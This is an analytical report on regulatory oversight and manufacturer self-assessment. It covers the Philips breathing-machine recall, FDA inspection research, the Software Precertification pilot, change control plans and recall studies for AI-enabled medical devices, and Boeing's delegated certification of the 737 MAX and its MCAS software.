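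Before the recall, FDA investigators could have asked to see Philips's complaint files, its CAPA records and the 2018 inquiry, which relied on doubtful assumptions about filters and healthy lungs. The old rules did shield management reviews, so an investigator on a routine visit in 2020 might not have learned that executives were discussing the foam. The new access rule would have helped at Philips, but only for the last year or so before the recall. ProPublica found that FDA device inspections began to fall in 2018, two years before the pandemic made visits difficult, and that warning letters dropped from 217 in 2012 to 27 in 2022.

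### The inspection, the consent decree and the later tests

After the recall, an FDA investigator spent 21 days investigating between 26 August and 9 November 2021, and traced the foam problem to 2015 in the resulting Form 483. The investigator knew what to look for and found it quickly, as the French regulator had when it visited PIP.

The visit also revealed the 2018 maintenance instruction, which Philips had never reported. The FDA later classified it as a Class I recall, the agency's most serious category, MedTech Dive reported. Patients and doctors therefore learned of the ventilator recall almost four years after it began.

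In 2024 Philips accepted a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement. Philips' *Respironics FAQ* (2026) links the decree to the recall, the 2021 inspection and the Form 483. Under the decree, the company stopped selling new sleep apnea machines and some other respiratory devices in the United States. Within days the FDA disclosed that it had received 561 reports of deaths, according to ProPublica's *FDA Repeatedly Rejected Safety Claims*. These reports reflect suspected links to the machines and do not establish that the foam caused the deaths.

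The danger posed by the foam remains in dispute. After the recall, Philips hired independent laboratories, and it has since maintained that the machines are unlikely to cause "appreciable harm". FDA officials repeatedly challenged this in emails to the company, and in October 2023 the agency asked for more tests. In May 2026, Philips said these tests were complete and had confirmed the earlier findings, while some ventilator testing continued. The company also said the FDA had expressed no concerns about the validity or objectivity of the testing.

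If Philips is right, its own assessments of December 2020 and January 2021 overstated the risk. That would be good news for patients, but it would not justify the company's 2018 decision to close its inquiry on poor evidence, because it had none of these results at the time.

According to ProPublica, laboratories hired by Philips found that the silicone foam in its replacement machines also gave off chemicals, including formaldehyde. Philips says these machines are safe. The FDA investigator noted that a different Philips machine with silicone foam had failed an emissions test in August 2021, and that the company had documented no risk analysis afterwards.

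### Do inspections predict recalls?

Philips is one company, and its failures may not be typical. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, examined 4,767 FDA inspections of device plants and 2,863 recalls between 2000 and 2006. They asked whether a plant with a bad inspection was more likely to have a recall later, and whether it mattered if the investigator had been to the plant before.

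They used a Cox model, which estimates how factors change the hazard of a recall, roughly the rate at which recalls occur at a plant. The model gives each factor a coefficient, β, and multiplies the hazard by *e* to the power β. Their controls included the plant's earlier recalls, its number of products and the risk class of its devices.

Inspection outcomes did help predict recalls. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* gives a coefficient of −0.41 for inspections that called for no action, compared with those that led to official action by the FDA. Since *e* to the power −0.41 is 0.66, the hazard of a recall was about a third lower after a clean inspection. It was about a quarter lower when the investigator found problems and left the plant to correct them voluntarily.

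This difference shrank as the same investigator kept returning, until the inspection result was no longer a reliable guide. The hazard also rose with repeat visits, whatever the investigator had concluded. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, it was 21 percent higher after the second and 57 percent higher after the third. The third-visit figure is less certain because the sample contained only 171 third visits, compared with 3,197 first visits.

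The pattern does not seem to arise because the FDA sends the same investigators back to its most troubled plants, since neither a plant's previous inspection result nor its recent recalls predicted whether it would get a familiar investigator. Simple leniency does not fit well either, since returning investigators called for official action about as often as new ones. An investigator's return was associated with a hazard about 40 percent lower when somebody else had inspected the plant in between, whereas consecutive visits by the same person were associated with a higher hazard. This suggests that knowledge of a plant is useful, but that a plant also needs a different investigator now and then.

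The paper recommends rotating investigators. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, puts the benefit at 100 fewer recalls a year, or 20 percent. This figure is a projection from observational data about the early 2000s. An FDA trial that randomly assigned new investigators to some plants would be a much better test.

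### What a recall count measures

Ball and his colleagues treat a recall as a sign of poor quality. Sometimes it is, but a recall happens only if someone also detects the fault and the maker decides to act:

recalls = serious faults × share detected × share of those that lead to a recall

A hypothetical plant with 10 serious faults might detect nine and recall the product each time, while another with 20 might detect eight and issue four recalls. The worse plant would have fewer than half as many recalls. Philips issued no public recall over its foam between 2015 and 2020, so a study that judged quality by recalls in those years would have rated the company as good on that fault.

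For the same reason, a rise in recalls after repeated inspections could mean that a familiar investigator persuades the plant to admit more problems. The lower hazard when investigators return after a gap counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

Other studies of recalls face the same difficulty. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers devices that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017, notes that people are more likely to notice faults in devices they use often. It also cites the Essure contraceptive implant, which its maker withdrew from the market without a formal recall despite major safety concerns. The database entry for a recall also may not show its cause. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* gives the example of a heart pump that its maker recalled in 2012 because a part kept disconnecting. The entry does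 not show that the FDA had approved a change to that part two years earlier.

These limits affect the most favorable statistic about self-assessment in this industry, GAO's finding that makers identified the problem in 96 percent of the 3,934 device recalls begun in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The FDA identified the problem in 145 recalls, formally requested one more, and ordered none. The figures cover only faults that led to recalls, so they do not measure how many faults makers missed or how long makers waited to act. The Philips recall, which the company began itself, is presumably among the 96 percent.

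The FDA's share might also be higher if the agency had more staff. Its officials told GAO that they often don't read makers' progress reports on recalls or check in person that customers have acted. They had begun hiring three more recall staff, but a federal hiring freeze stopped them in early 2025.

### Late reports

Reports of injuries and malfunctions should alert the FDA to problems before any recall, but device makers write many of these reports. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a 2025 study of 4.43 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, the researchers compared the date the maker said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

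Manufacturers filed 71 percent of adverse event reports within the required 30 days of learning of the event. They filed 4.5 percent between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1 percent later than that. The remaining 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late. The BMJ announced that over 1.2 million missed the deadline, but that figure includes the reports with missing or invalid dates. Schneider (2025) describes the larger total more accurately in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*.

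The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent of those for high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent for low-risk devices. More than half of all late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices, so the FDA could address much of the problem by pursuing a few companies. The study could not show why manufacturers reported late or whether the delays harmed patients.

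Its method may also miss some late reports, because the makers supply the date from which lateness is measured. The FDA instructs companies that send a follow-up report to enter a newer date in place of the one on which they first learned of the problem. ProPublica compared public records with copies of the original reports and found changed dates on one in five of more than 100,000 reports from two dozen large makers. The agency keeps the earlier versions, but the public database does not show them.

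An editorial published with the BMJ study argues for active surveillance, in which researchers look for harm in data from ordinary medical visits instead of waiting for makers to report it. The FDA has tried to build such a system. In 2016 it gave $3 million to a non-profit consortium, whose members include device makers such as Philips, to combine health records, insurance claims and patient registries. ProPublica found that after seven years and millions of dollars, the system still did not exist. The consortium said building it would cost up to $50 million a year.

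## The FDA's trial of certifying software firms instead of products

In July 2017 the FDA began the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, to find out whether it could appraise a company once and then review its products lightly or not at all. The agency's system for reviewing devices dates from 1976 and was designed for products that change slowly. A breathing machine may stay on sale for years with few changes, but companies may revise medical software every few weeks. The pilot is the closest precedent for certifying an AI developer instead of each model it releases.

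More than 100 companies showed interest, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They agreed to accept site visits and to share the measures they used to develop, test and maintain their software. One of the FDA's selection criteria was a demonstrated record of quality. That made sense for a first trial, but it limited what the agency could learn about whether its appraisals could distinguish good companies from poor ones.

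### The plan

The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) describes the planned scheme. A team from the agency, or later from an accredited private appraiser, would spend two to five days with a company and judge its "culture of quality and organizational excellence", looking for product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. The company would choose which business units to put forward and which processes and measurements best showed its excellence. The FDA did not intend the appraisal to be an audit or to look mainly for breaches of the rules.

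Some of the suggested measurements had little to do with safety. In one example, a company shows that it learns from its customers by tracking critical defects and complaints, but also time to market, user retention and the ratio of positive to negative comments after a new feature. A sleep app could score well on retention and comments even if it did nothing for insomnia.

A company that passed would receive one of two levels of certification. Level 1 was for companies with a limited track record, including those that had never sold a medical device, and Level 2 was for companies with a proven track record. The review a product needed would depend on its risk and the company's level. For example, a meditation app that claims to relieve anxiety would need a shortened review from a Level 1 company and no review from a Level 2 company. New software that diagnosed or treated a critical condition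 would need the shortened review at either level, but minor updates to it would need none.

The shortened review still covered the product's clinical data, hazards and cybersecurity. It left out documents about the company's software development process, which the appraisers would already have examined. After release, the company would monitor how its products performed and send the FDA regular summaries, perhaps every quarter. A merger or a recurring safety problem could lead to a new appraisal.

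### What the FDA tested

The agency first tried the method on products it had already reviewed. Staff wrote a mock appraisal summary, drawing on site visits and public comments, and combined it with extracts from an old application. Experienced reviewers generally reported that they could reach a decision from this material. In its 2019 update the FDA called the package "sufficient" for a review. But the summary did not describe a real company's appraisal, and the reviewers' reports that they could reach a decision don't show that the decision would be right.

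The next tests used real appraisals, which took three or four days and involved at least five kinds of specialist. For some products, the FDA compared an ordinary review with one based on the appraisal and a reduced file. The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports that reviewers varied in what further information they needed to reach the same result as the ordinary review. The agency also found plenty of data on how people used the products, but had more trouble finding measurements of whether patients' health improved.

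The FDA decided every application in these tests through its traditional review, so no company ever sold a product based on its certificate. *Comprehensive Analysis of Clinical Studies and Regulations of Therapeutic Applications* therefore overstates the pilot's role when it describes Somryst, an insomnia treatment from Pear Therapeutics, as the first product cleared under Pre-Cert.

The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), is more cautious than the 2019 update. The early appraisals had no preset criteria, and their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. Brief summaries of an appraisal left readers with more questions than answers, especially reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. The FDA collected 250 possible measurements of a company's performance but did not establish which ones predicted safe products.

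The trial's most important finding was that appraising a company could not replace reviewing clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The FDA was not yet ready even to identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A company can have excellent coding and testing practices and still build an app on a mistaken idea about a disease, so somebody has to review the clinical evidence for that app.

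### Critics and the legal limits

In October 2018, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA to question its legal authority for the program and ask how the appraisals would work. The FDA acknowledged in its 2019 plan that it might need new powers to carry out the program in full.

In *Assessing the Food and Drug Administration's Risk-Based Framework for Software Precertification*, Alon, Stern and Torous (2020) applied the program's risk categories to 120 leading health apps for six conditions, including depression, diabetes and schizophrenia. They judged that 58 would need no review if made by any certified company and 62 might need one. The exempt apps were more likely to collect health information such as step counts (41 percent, compared with 15 percent of the others). No standard feature reliably separated the two groups.

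This last result is weaker than it seems, since the categories depend on an app's medical purpose, not its features. The study's more troubling result is that only five of the 20 depression apps counted as targeting a serious condition, and the other 15 a non-serious one. Under the FDA's plan, companies would have proposed a category for the agency to confirm, so a company could have avoided review by describing its app modestly.

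*Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance*, a review of digital health rules, criticizes the pilot for favoring large corporations, although many innovations come from smaller firms. The FDA could not easily have added more companies of any size. The pilot had nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies.

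Another obstacle was the legal route the FDA used, De Novo classification. It is for new kinds of device that pose low or moderate risk, and few of the nine companies' products qualified. When the FDA classifies a device this way, it also sets conditions for later devices of the same kind, whoever makes them, so special conditions written for a Pre-Cert company would have applied to competitors that nobody had appraised.

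The agency also could not require the nine firms to hand over anything that the law did not already demand. They volunteered a good deal, but each supplied different information, and the FDA struggled to turn it into a repeatable method. It concluded in 2022 that the scheme was not practical under existing law. In July 2026, the FDA still stated on its page about the completed pilot, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, that the new approach would require legislation.

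New legislation would have solved only some of these problems. Congress could let the FDA enroll more companies and demand their data, but appraising a company would still not show whether a particular product works.

### Approving updates in advance

Congress did change the law in December 2022, three months after the pilot ended, but on a narrower point. It confirmed that the FDA may approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker applying to sell a device describes future changes to it. The maker can later make those changes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, finalized at the end of 2024, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

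Suppose a company sells a program that flags possible brain bleeds on adults' CT scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first. The company's approved plan allows it to retrain the model on images from new scanners. Before each release, it must test the model on 1,000 scans not used in training, 200 of which show a bleed. The model must flag at least 90 percent of the scans with bleeds and leave at least 88 percent of the others unflagged.

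The company retrains the model with images from a new scanner. The new version flags 186 of the 200 bleeds (93 percent) and leaves 728 of the 800 other scans unflagged (91 percent). The plan covers this kind of change and the new version meets both limits, so the company can release it, keep a record of the test and tell its users.

Later the company retrains the model to read children's scans, and the new version flags 97 percent of the bleeds. The plan doesn't cover this update, however well it scores, because the FDA approved the program and the test for adults, so the company has to submit a new application. The plan also wouldn't cover a new version for adults that flagged more bleeds but passed over only 83 percent of the scans without bleeds.

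Unlike a Pre-Cert certificate, the plan does not require the FDA to judge a company's culture. The company still tests its own model, so this remains first-line self-assessment. But the FDA has agreed to the test and the pass marks beforehand, which keeps the company from choosing the standard after it sees the result.

However, a plan's value depends on the quality of its test. A model that would flag 88 percent of bleeds in the long run has a little over a one in five chance of flagging at least 180 in a sample of 200. If the company may keep retraining and testing until something passes, its chance of releasing a substandard model grows, so a good plan would limit the attempts or at least record them. If the test scans all come from large city hospitals, the company and the FDA may also both miss problems at small rural ones. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review that found that AI programs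 with strong clinical data before release "frequently" do worse in varied real-world settings.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by July 2025, according to TechTarget. Nearly all reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker does not have to test the device prospectively on patients.

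Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, asked whether the devices that lacked such evidence were the ones that failed. They matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and checked the agency's public summaries for any clinical validation, either in a trial or on existing patient data. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 percent), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement.

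Devices with no reported validation had higher odds of a recall (odds ratio 2.8, 95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If makers recalled 4 percent of devices with reported validation, for example, that ratio would imply recalls of about 10 percent of otherwise similar devices without it. The estimate was adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

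The most widely reported result was that 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Part of this difference may arise because many AI devices were too new in 2024 to have had a late recall, unlike the older devices in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, the source of the comparison. But the study also estimated the time to first recall with a method that allows for short follow-up. By that estimate, 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year and another 3.1 percent over the next two, so the risk still seems highest early on.

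It is much less certain that missing validation causes recalls. A company may have validated its device without the FDA's summary mentioning it, and companies that skip clinical tests may be careless in other ways. Some of the recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards, which a clinical test of the algorithm would probably not have revealed. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Wider use of their devices could also explain the difference, since the analysis did not adjust for it.

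The study also left out software updates that weren't labeled as recalls. This omission matters more for AI than for breathing machines, because a company can sometimes correct a model overnight without collecting anything from customers. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time makers had recalled 43 of them. The estimated hazard of a recall was 39 percent higher for devices with missing information about clinical studies than for devices with published studies. But the 95 percent interval ran from 16 percent lower to about three and a half times as high, so the data are also compatible with no difference. The abstract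 nevertheless reports an association, a firmer claim than the interval justifies.

Ren and colleagues also looked at reports of problems after release. Devices flagged by a European tool that screens such reports had about four times the hazard of a recall, although the interval was again very wide, from almost no difference to 13 times. If the result holds up, user reports would be a better warning than gaps in the clinical evidence, but they arrive only after patients have started to depend on the device.

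## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated design approval

The FDA never let a company sell a product based on a Pre-Cert certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has gone much further. Through delegation, it authorizes employees of aircraft makers to approve their own company's designs on the government's behalf. Boeing employees did most of the approval work on the 737 MAX airliner, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

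### How delegation works

An airliner needs a type certificate before it can carry passengers. The maker has to show that the design meets each safety requirement, and the FAA has to find that it does. When the FAA delegates that finding, one engineer at the company prepares the evidence and another employee, acting for the FAA, decides whether it is good enough.

For decades the FAA appointed these people individually, as designated engineering representatives. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, and an FAA contact supervised each one's work. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it had fully introduced by 2009. Under ODA the FAA authorizes a company, and the company appoints and supervises the employees who act for the agency. During the MAX program these employees were called authorized representatives.

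The change weakened the representatives' ties to the agency. Former representatives at Boeing said they rarely dealt with the FAA directly, according to The Daily Herald's *Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* (2019). Boeing managers and advisers passed information between them, partly because FAA specialists had been receiving so many inquiries. The FAA described its job as overseeing Boeing's system "to ensure procedures are followed", which is a process audit.

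Under the program, companies were meant to approve familiar, low-risk designs while the FAA concentrated on new and safety-critical ones. This works only if somebody correctly identifies what is new. On the MAX, the FAA left that to Boeing, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), an article about an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

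The audit also found that the FAA office dedicated to Boeing had 47 people, 25 of them engineers and technical project managers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. That is about 60 members of Boeing's unit for each of those 25 FAA employees, who also had their own certification work.

### The 96 percent claim

Boeing is often said to have certified 96 percent of its own work. *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* (Kitroeff, Gelles and Nicas, 2019), a New York Times investigation, is the source of the figure. As reprinted in The Bulletin under the title *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis*, it reports that by 2018 the FAA was letting Boeing certify 96 percent of its own work, "according to an agency official". The figure therefore rests on one official and describes the company's work in general, a year after the FAA had certified the MAX.

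Better figures for the MAX itself appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which cites the inspector general's counts of the certification tasks that the FAA delegated on the plane. The report is the most detailed account of the program and draws on some 600,000 pages of records. An earlier audit, the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), gives a comparable figure for one unnamed manufacturer.

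| Share approved by the maker | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Boeing's work in general, by 2018 | An FAA official, quoted in 2019 |
| About 94% | Certification activities at four US aircraft makers, 2018 | FAA data |
| About 90% | One maker's design decisions on all its aircraft | Inspector general, 2015 |
| 87% (79 of 91 tasks) | The 737 MAX, November 2016 | Inspector general, 2020 |
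| 32% (28 of 87 tasks) | The 737 MAX, 2013 | Inspector general, 2020 |

The increase on the MAX from 32 to 87 percent is more revealing than the 96 percent because it shows that the FAA kept most of the work at first, then delegated it as certification approached. *How FAA delegated a pivotal 737 safety analysis to Boeing* (Gates, 2019) reported that FAA managers pushed the agency's engineers to delegate safety assessments and approve the results quickly.

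Even so, the percentage of tasks delegated is a poor measure of danger. Boeing could safely have approved 87 percent of them if the FAA had kept everything that could bring down the aircraft. But the FAA also delegated the safety documents for the flight-control software involved in both crashes, which it had originally intended to review itself.

### What FAA inspectors checked

The 2015 audit had already shown that the FAA was doing a poor job of supervising companies with delegated powers. The agency required a checklist every year and a team audit every two years. The inspector general's staff reviewed the team audits of five companies in fiscal years 2013 and 2014 and judged about half of the 123 findings to be minor, such as paperwork errors. In one case, the FAA objected that a company had used its marketing name instead of its official name on a technical document. In another, inspectors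 found informal notes that should have been removed from a project folder, and the matter took more than a year to resolve.

Meanwhile, the inspectors did not review the work of most of the manufacturing staff who acted for the FAA. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 of these staff and reviewed the work of nine in a year. The inspector general's statistician thought an adequate sample would be almost 60. On the six oversight teams the auditors examined, 44 percent of inspectors and engineers did not complete the minimum number of inspections.

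The FAA also had no good way to decide how many people it needed. Its staffing model treated all delegated companies alike, regardless of size, and left out the Boeing office. The Department of Transportation OIG recommended that the FAA look at whole systems and concentrate on the riskiest work, such as innovative designs. The agency was developing a new method but did not expect to introduce it before 2016, when the MAX was already in flight tests.

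### What MCAS did and how Boeing rated it

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle grew too large in certain conditions, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airliners rarely make in ordinary service.

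Aircraft designers rate each possible malfunction as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The maker must show that malfunctions with worse ratings are less likely, and US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic one. After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic.

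That rating depended on how quickly pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that a pilot who felt the controls become heavy would immediately adjust the stabilizer to relieve the force. Boeing took this assumption from FAA guidance, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Other FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds.

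Boeing had early evidence against the assumption. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". One trial cannot show how long pilots usually take, but it was a good reason to run more. Boeing instead recorded the result in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four of its authorized representatives knew of the result, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said the rules did not require it to share the document.

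The software also depended on one sensor at a time, although every MAX carried two. According to a fact sheet from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), this went against long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. If Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as catastrophic, it could not have defended a design in which one broken sensor would cause one. In 2015 an authorized representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

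### The cost of calling it new

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on that contract alone.

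In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, emphasizing a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan. But in 2020 a Boeing lawyer told the committee that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS. Keeping the name doesn't establish how prominently Boeing described the system to the FAA.

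According to the inspector general's 2021 audit, Boeing did not identify MCAS as a significant change, so the FAA did not concentrate on it. The agency had a limited number of engineers and assigned them to the changes Boeing had listed as significant.

### The redesign of 2016

Flight tests then led Boeing to make the software more powerful. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that could also act at low speed, to improve the aircraft's behavior near a stall. The original MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees per activation, and the new version by up to 2.5 degrees.

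One of these managers was Michael Teal, the program's chief project engineer. He later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the advice of the program's engineers, none of whom he directly supervised.

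A few hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the manual for flight crews. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, which made MCAS more dangerous. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures after the redesign. It had also never tested in a simulator what a crew would see and hear if a combination of failures led to an unwanted activation of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety documents as the design changed, and had never presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete function. According to Time, FAA engineers said that Boeing's safety analysis had understated the power of MCAS and overlooked its ability to reset and act again. Boeing replied that their comments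 contained "some significant mischaracterizations".

In June 2016 a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft because MCAS kept activating. An authorized representative raised concerns about this and about false sensor readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, but that a pilot who fought the software could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "no real requirement violation", and the representative did not tell the FAA.

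The FAA's test pilots knew of the redesigned, low-speed version of MCAS in the summer of 2016, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings to other FAA staff, though it played down the importance of the change. But the engineers who had to judge the safety assessment did not understand how MCAS worked or what repeated false activations could do. Different FAA offices each held part of the evidence, as the French authorities and TÜV had in the PIP case.

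### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a reconditioned angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches that cut its power.

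The following morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times as they fought to keep the nose up amid several alarms. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people.

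Other failures contributed to the first crash, including a faulty repair and an incomplete log, but an airliner's designers should expect ordinary failures like these. The crew who survived had an extra pilot with time to think, so their survival is weak evidence that two pilots could respond within four seconds.

### What Boeing and the FAA knew between the crashes

In early November 2018, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond if a false reading moved the stabilizer. Neither notice named MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing described the software to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

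In December the FAA estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, there would be 15 more crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. An average of 15 crashes over decades is compatible with none in the next few months, so the decision was not plainly unreasonable. But it left passengers dependent on pilots reacting quickly, and the Lion Air crash had just cast doubt on whether they would.

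The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the House committee a year later that he was not familiar with the details of this estimate. He also did not know about the 10-second simulator test, although it had come up at a widely reported hearing five weeks before his interview.

That same December, Boeing briefed the FAA on what it had left out of its analysis. FAA engineers asked detailed questions in January 2019 and drafted a review. The draft concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood, from the information Boeing had supplied, how MCAS worked or how it might affect other systems. Managers had not yet approved the draft when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed. They told the inspector general that the agency never finished it because they "considered it overtaken by events". The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the EU and Canada had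 done so.

### The alert that did not work

MCAS passed a safety assessment that contained a poor assumption. A related fault on the same aircraft is a simpler case, because Boeing knew the part did not work and kept delivering it.

The MAX came standard with a cockpit alert meant to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. But the alert worked only if the airline had also bought an optional display, so it did not function on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing had tested and accepted the alert's software in July 2015 without noticing the problem.

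Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017 and complained to its supplier. It planned to correct the software in 2020, when it would introduce a larger model, and an authorized representative agreed. Staff prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. A year later, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. It told the FAA and its customers only after the crash.

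Boeing said in May 2019 that it had followed its standard process for such problems, and that its experts had judged the missing alert did not affect safety. The FAA agreed that safety rules did not require the alert. But its acting head, Dan Elwell, told the committee that the alert was part of the approved design, so Boeing had to make it work on every aircraft it built. As of September 2020, the committee knew of no penalty.

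Boeing followed a procedure, but the defect still reached the aircraft. An audit of Boeing's process would have found a problem report, a repair date and the consent of an authorized representative. A simple product test that simulated different readings from the two sensors and checked for the alert would have exposed the fault on the first aircraft without the optional display. The alert could not have stopped MCAS, but it would have given pilots and mechanics a direct clue that a sensor was wrong.

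### Would the FAA have caught the fault?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argues that FAA specialists would probably have recognized the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the international reviewers and the inspector general independently reached the report's main factual conclusion, that the FAA did not understand the software it was certifying.

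It is harder to know what the FAA would have done with better information. Its guidance made the same optimistic assumption about pilots as Boeing's analysis, so an FAA engineer who received the original safety assessment might well have accepted it. The 10-second test result is the evidence most likely to have changed the outcome, because it directly contradicted that assumption. A regulator could review every document and still miss the fault if it never saw that result.

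The Department of Transportation OIG concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Part of the problem was the rule for changed products. The first 737 was certified in 1967, and the MAX had to meet a mixture of old and new requirements. The rule focused on the parts Boeing had changed and the areas they affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that this approach worked for separate changes but not for their cumulative effects, or for how a crew would experience them together.

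Boeing's staff came closer to identifying the fault than the regulator did. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the MAX for its return to service, the first two safety issues it listed were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands. Boeing's representatives had asked about the sensor in 2015 and the repeated commands in 2016. Boeing's staff asked the right questions in the first-line self-assessment, but people on the same program answered them, and nobody had to send the questions to the FAA.

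### The case for delegation

The FAA denies that it let Boeing approve its own aircraft. In a statement that Willis quotes in a trade magazine, the agency said it has "never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft". Its staff spent 110,000 hours on the MAX and flew or supported 297 test flights, according to The New York Times. Despite that effort, the agency's engineers did not adequately understand MCAS.

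The usual argument for delegation, that it gives regulators access to expertise, is stronger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review points out that most aviation authorities delegate so they can draw on a pool of specialists, and that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. The review criticized the FAA's staffing and knowledge of MCAS rather than delegation itself.

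Supporters also cite the safety record. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, a period with about 10 million flights a year. Delegation was compatible with that record, but good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control contributed too. The record also covers US airlines rather than aircraft designs, so it excludes both MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines flying an aircraft the FAA had certified.

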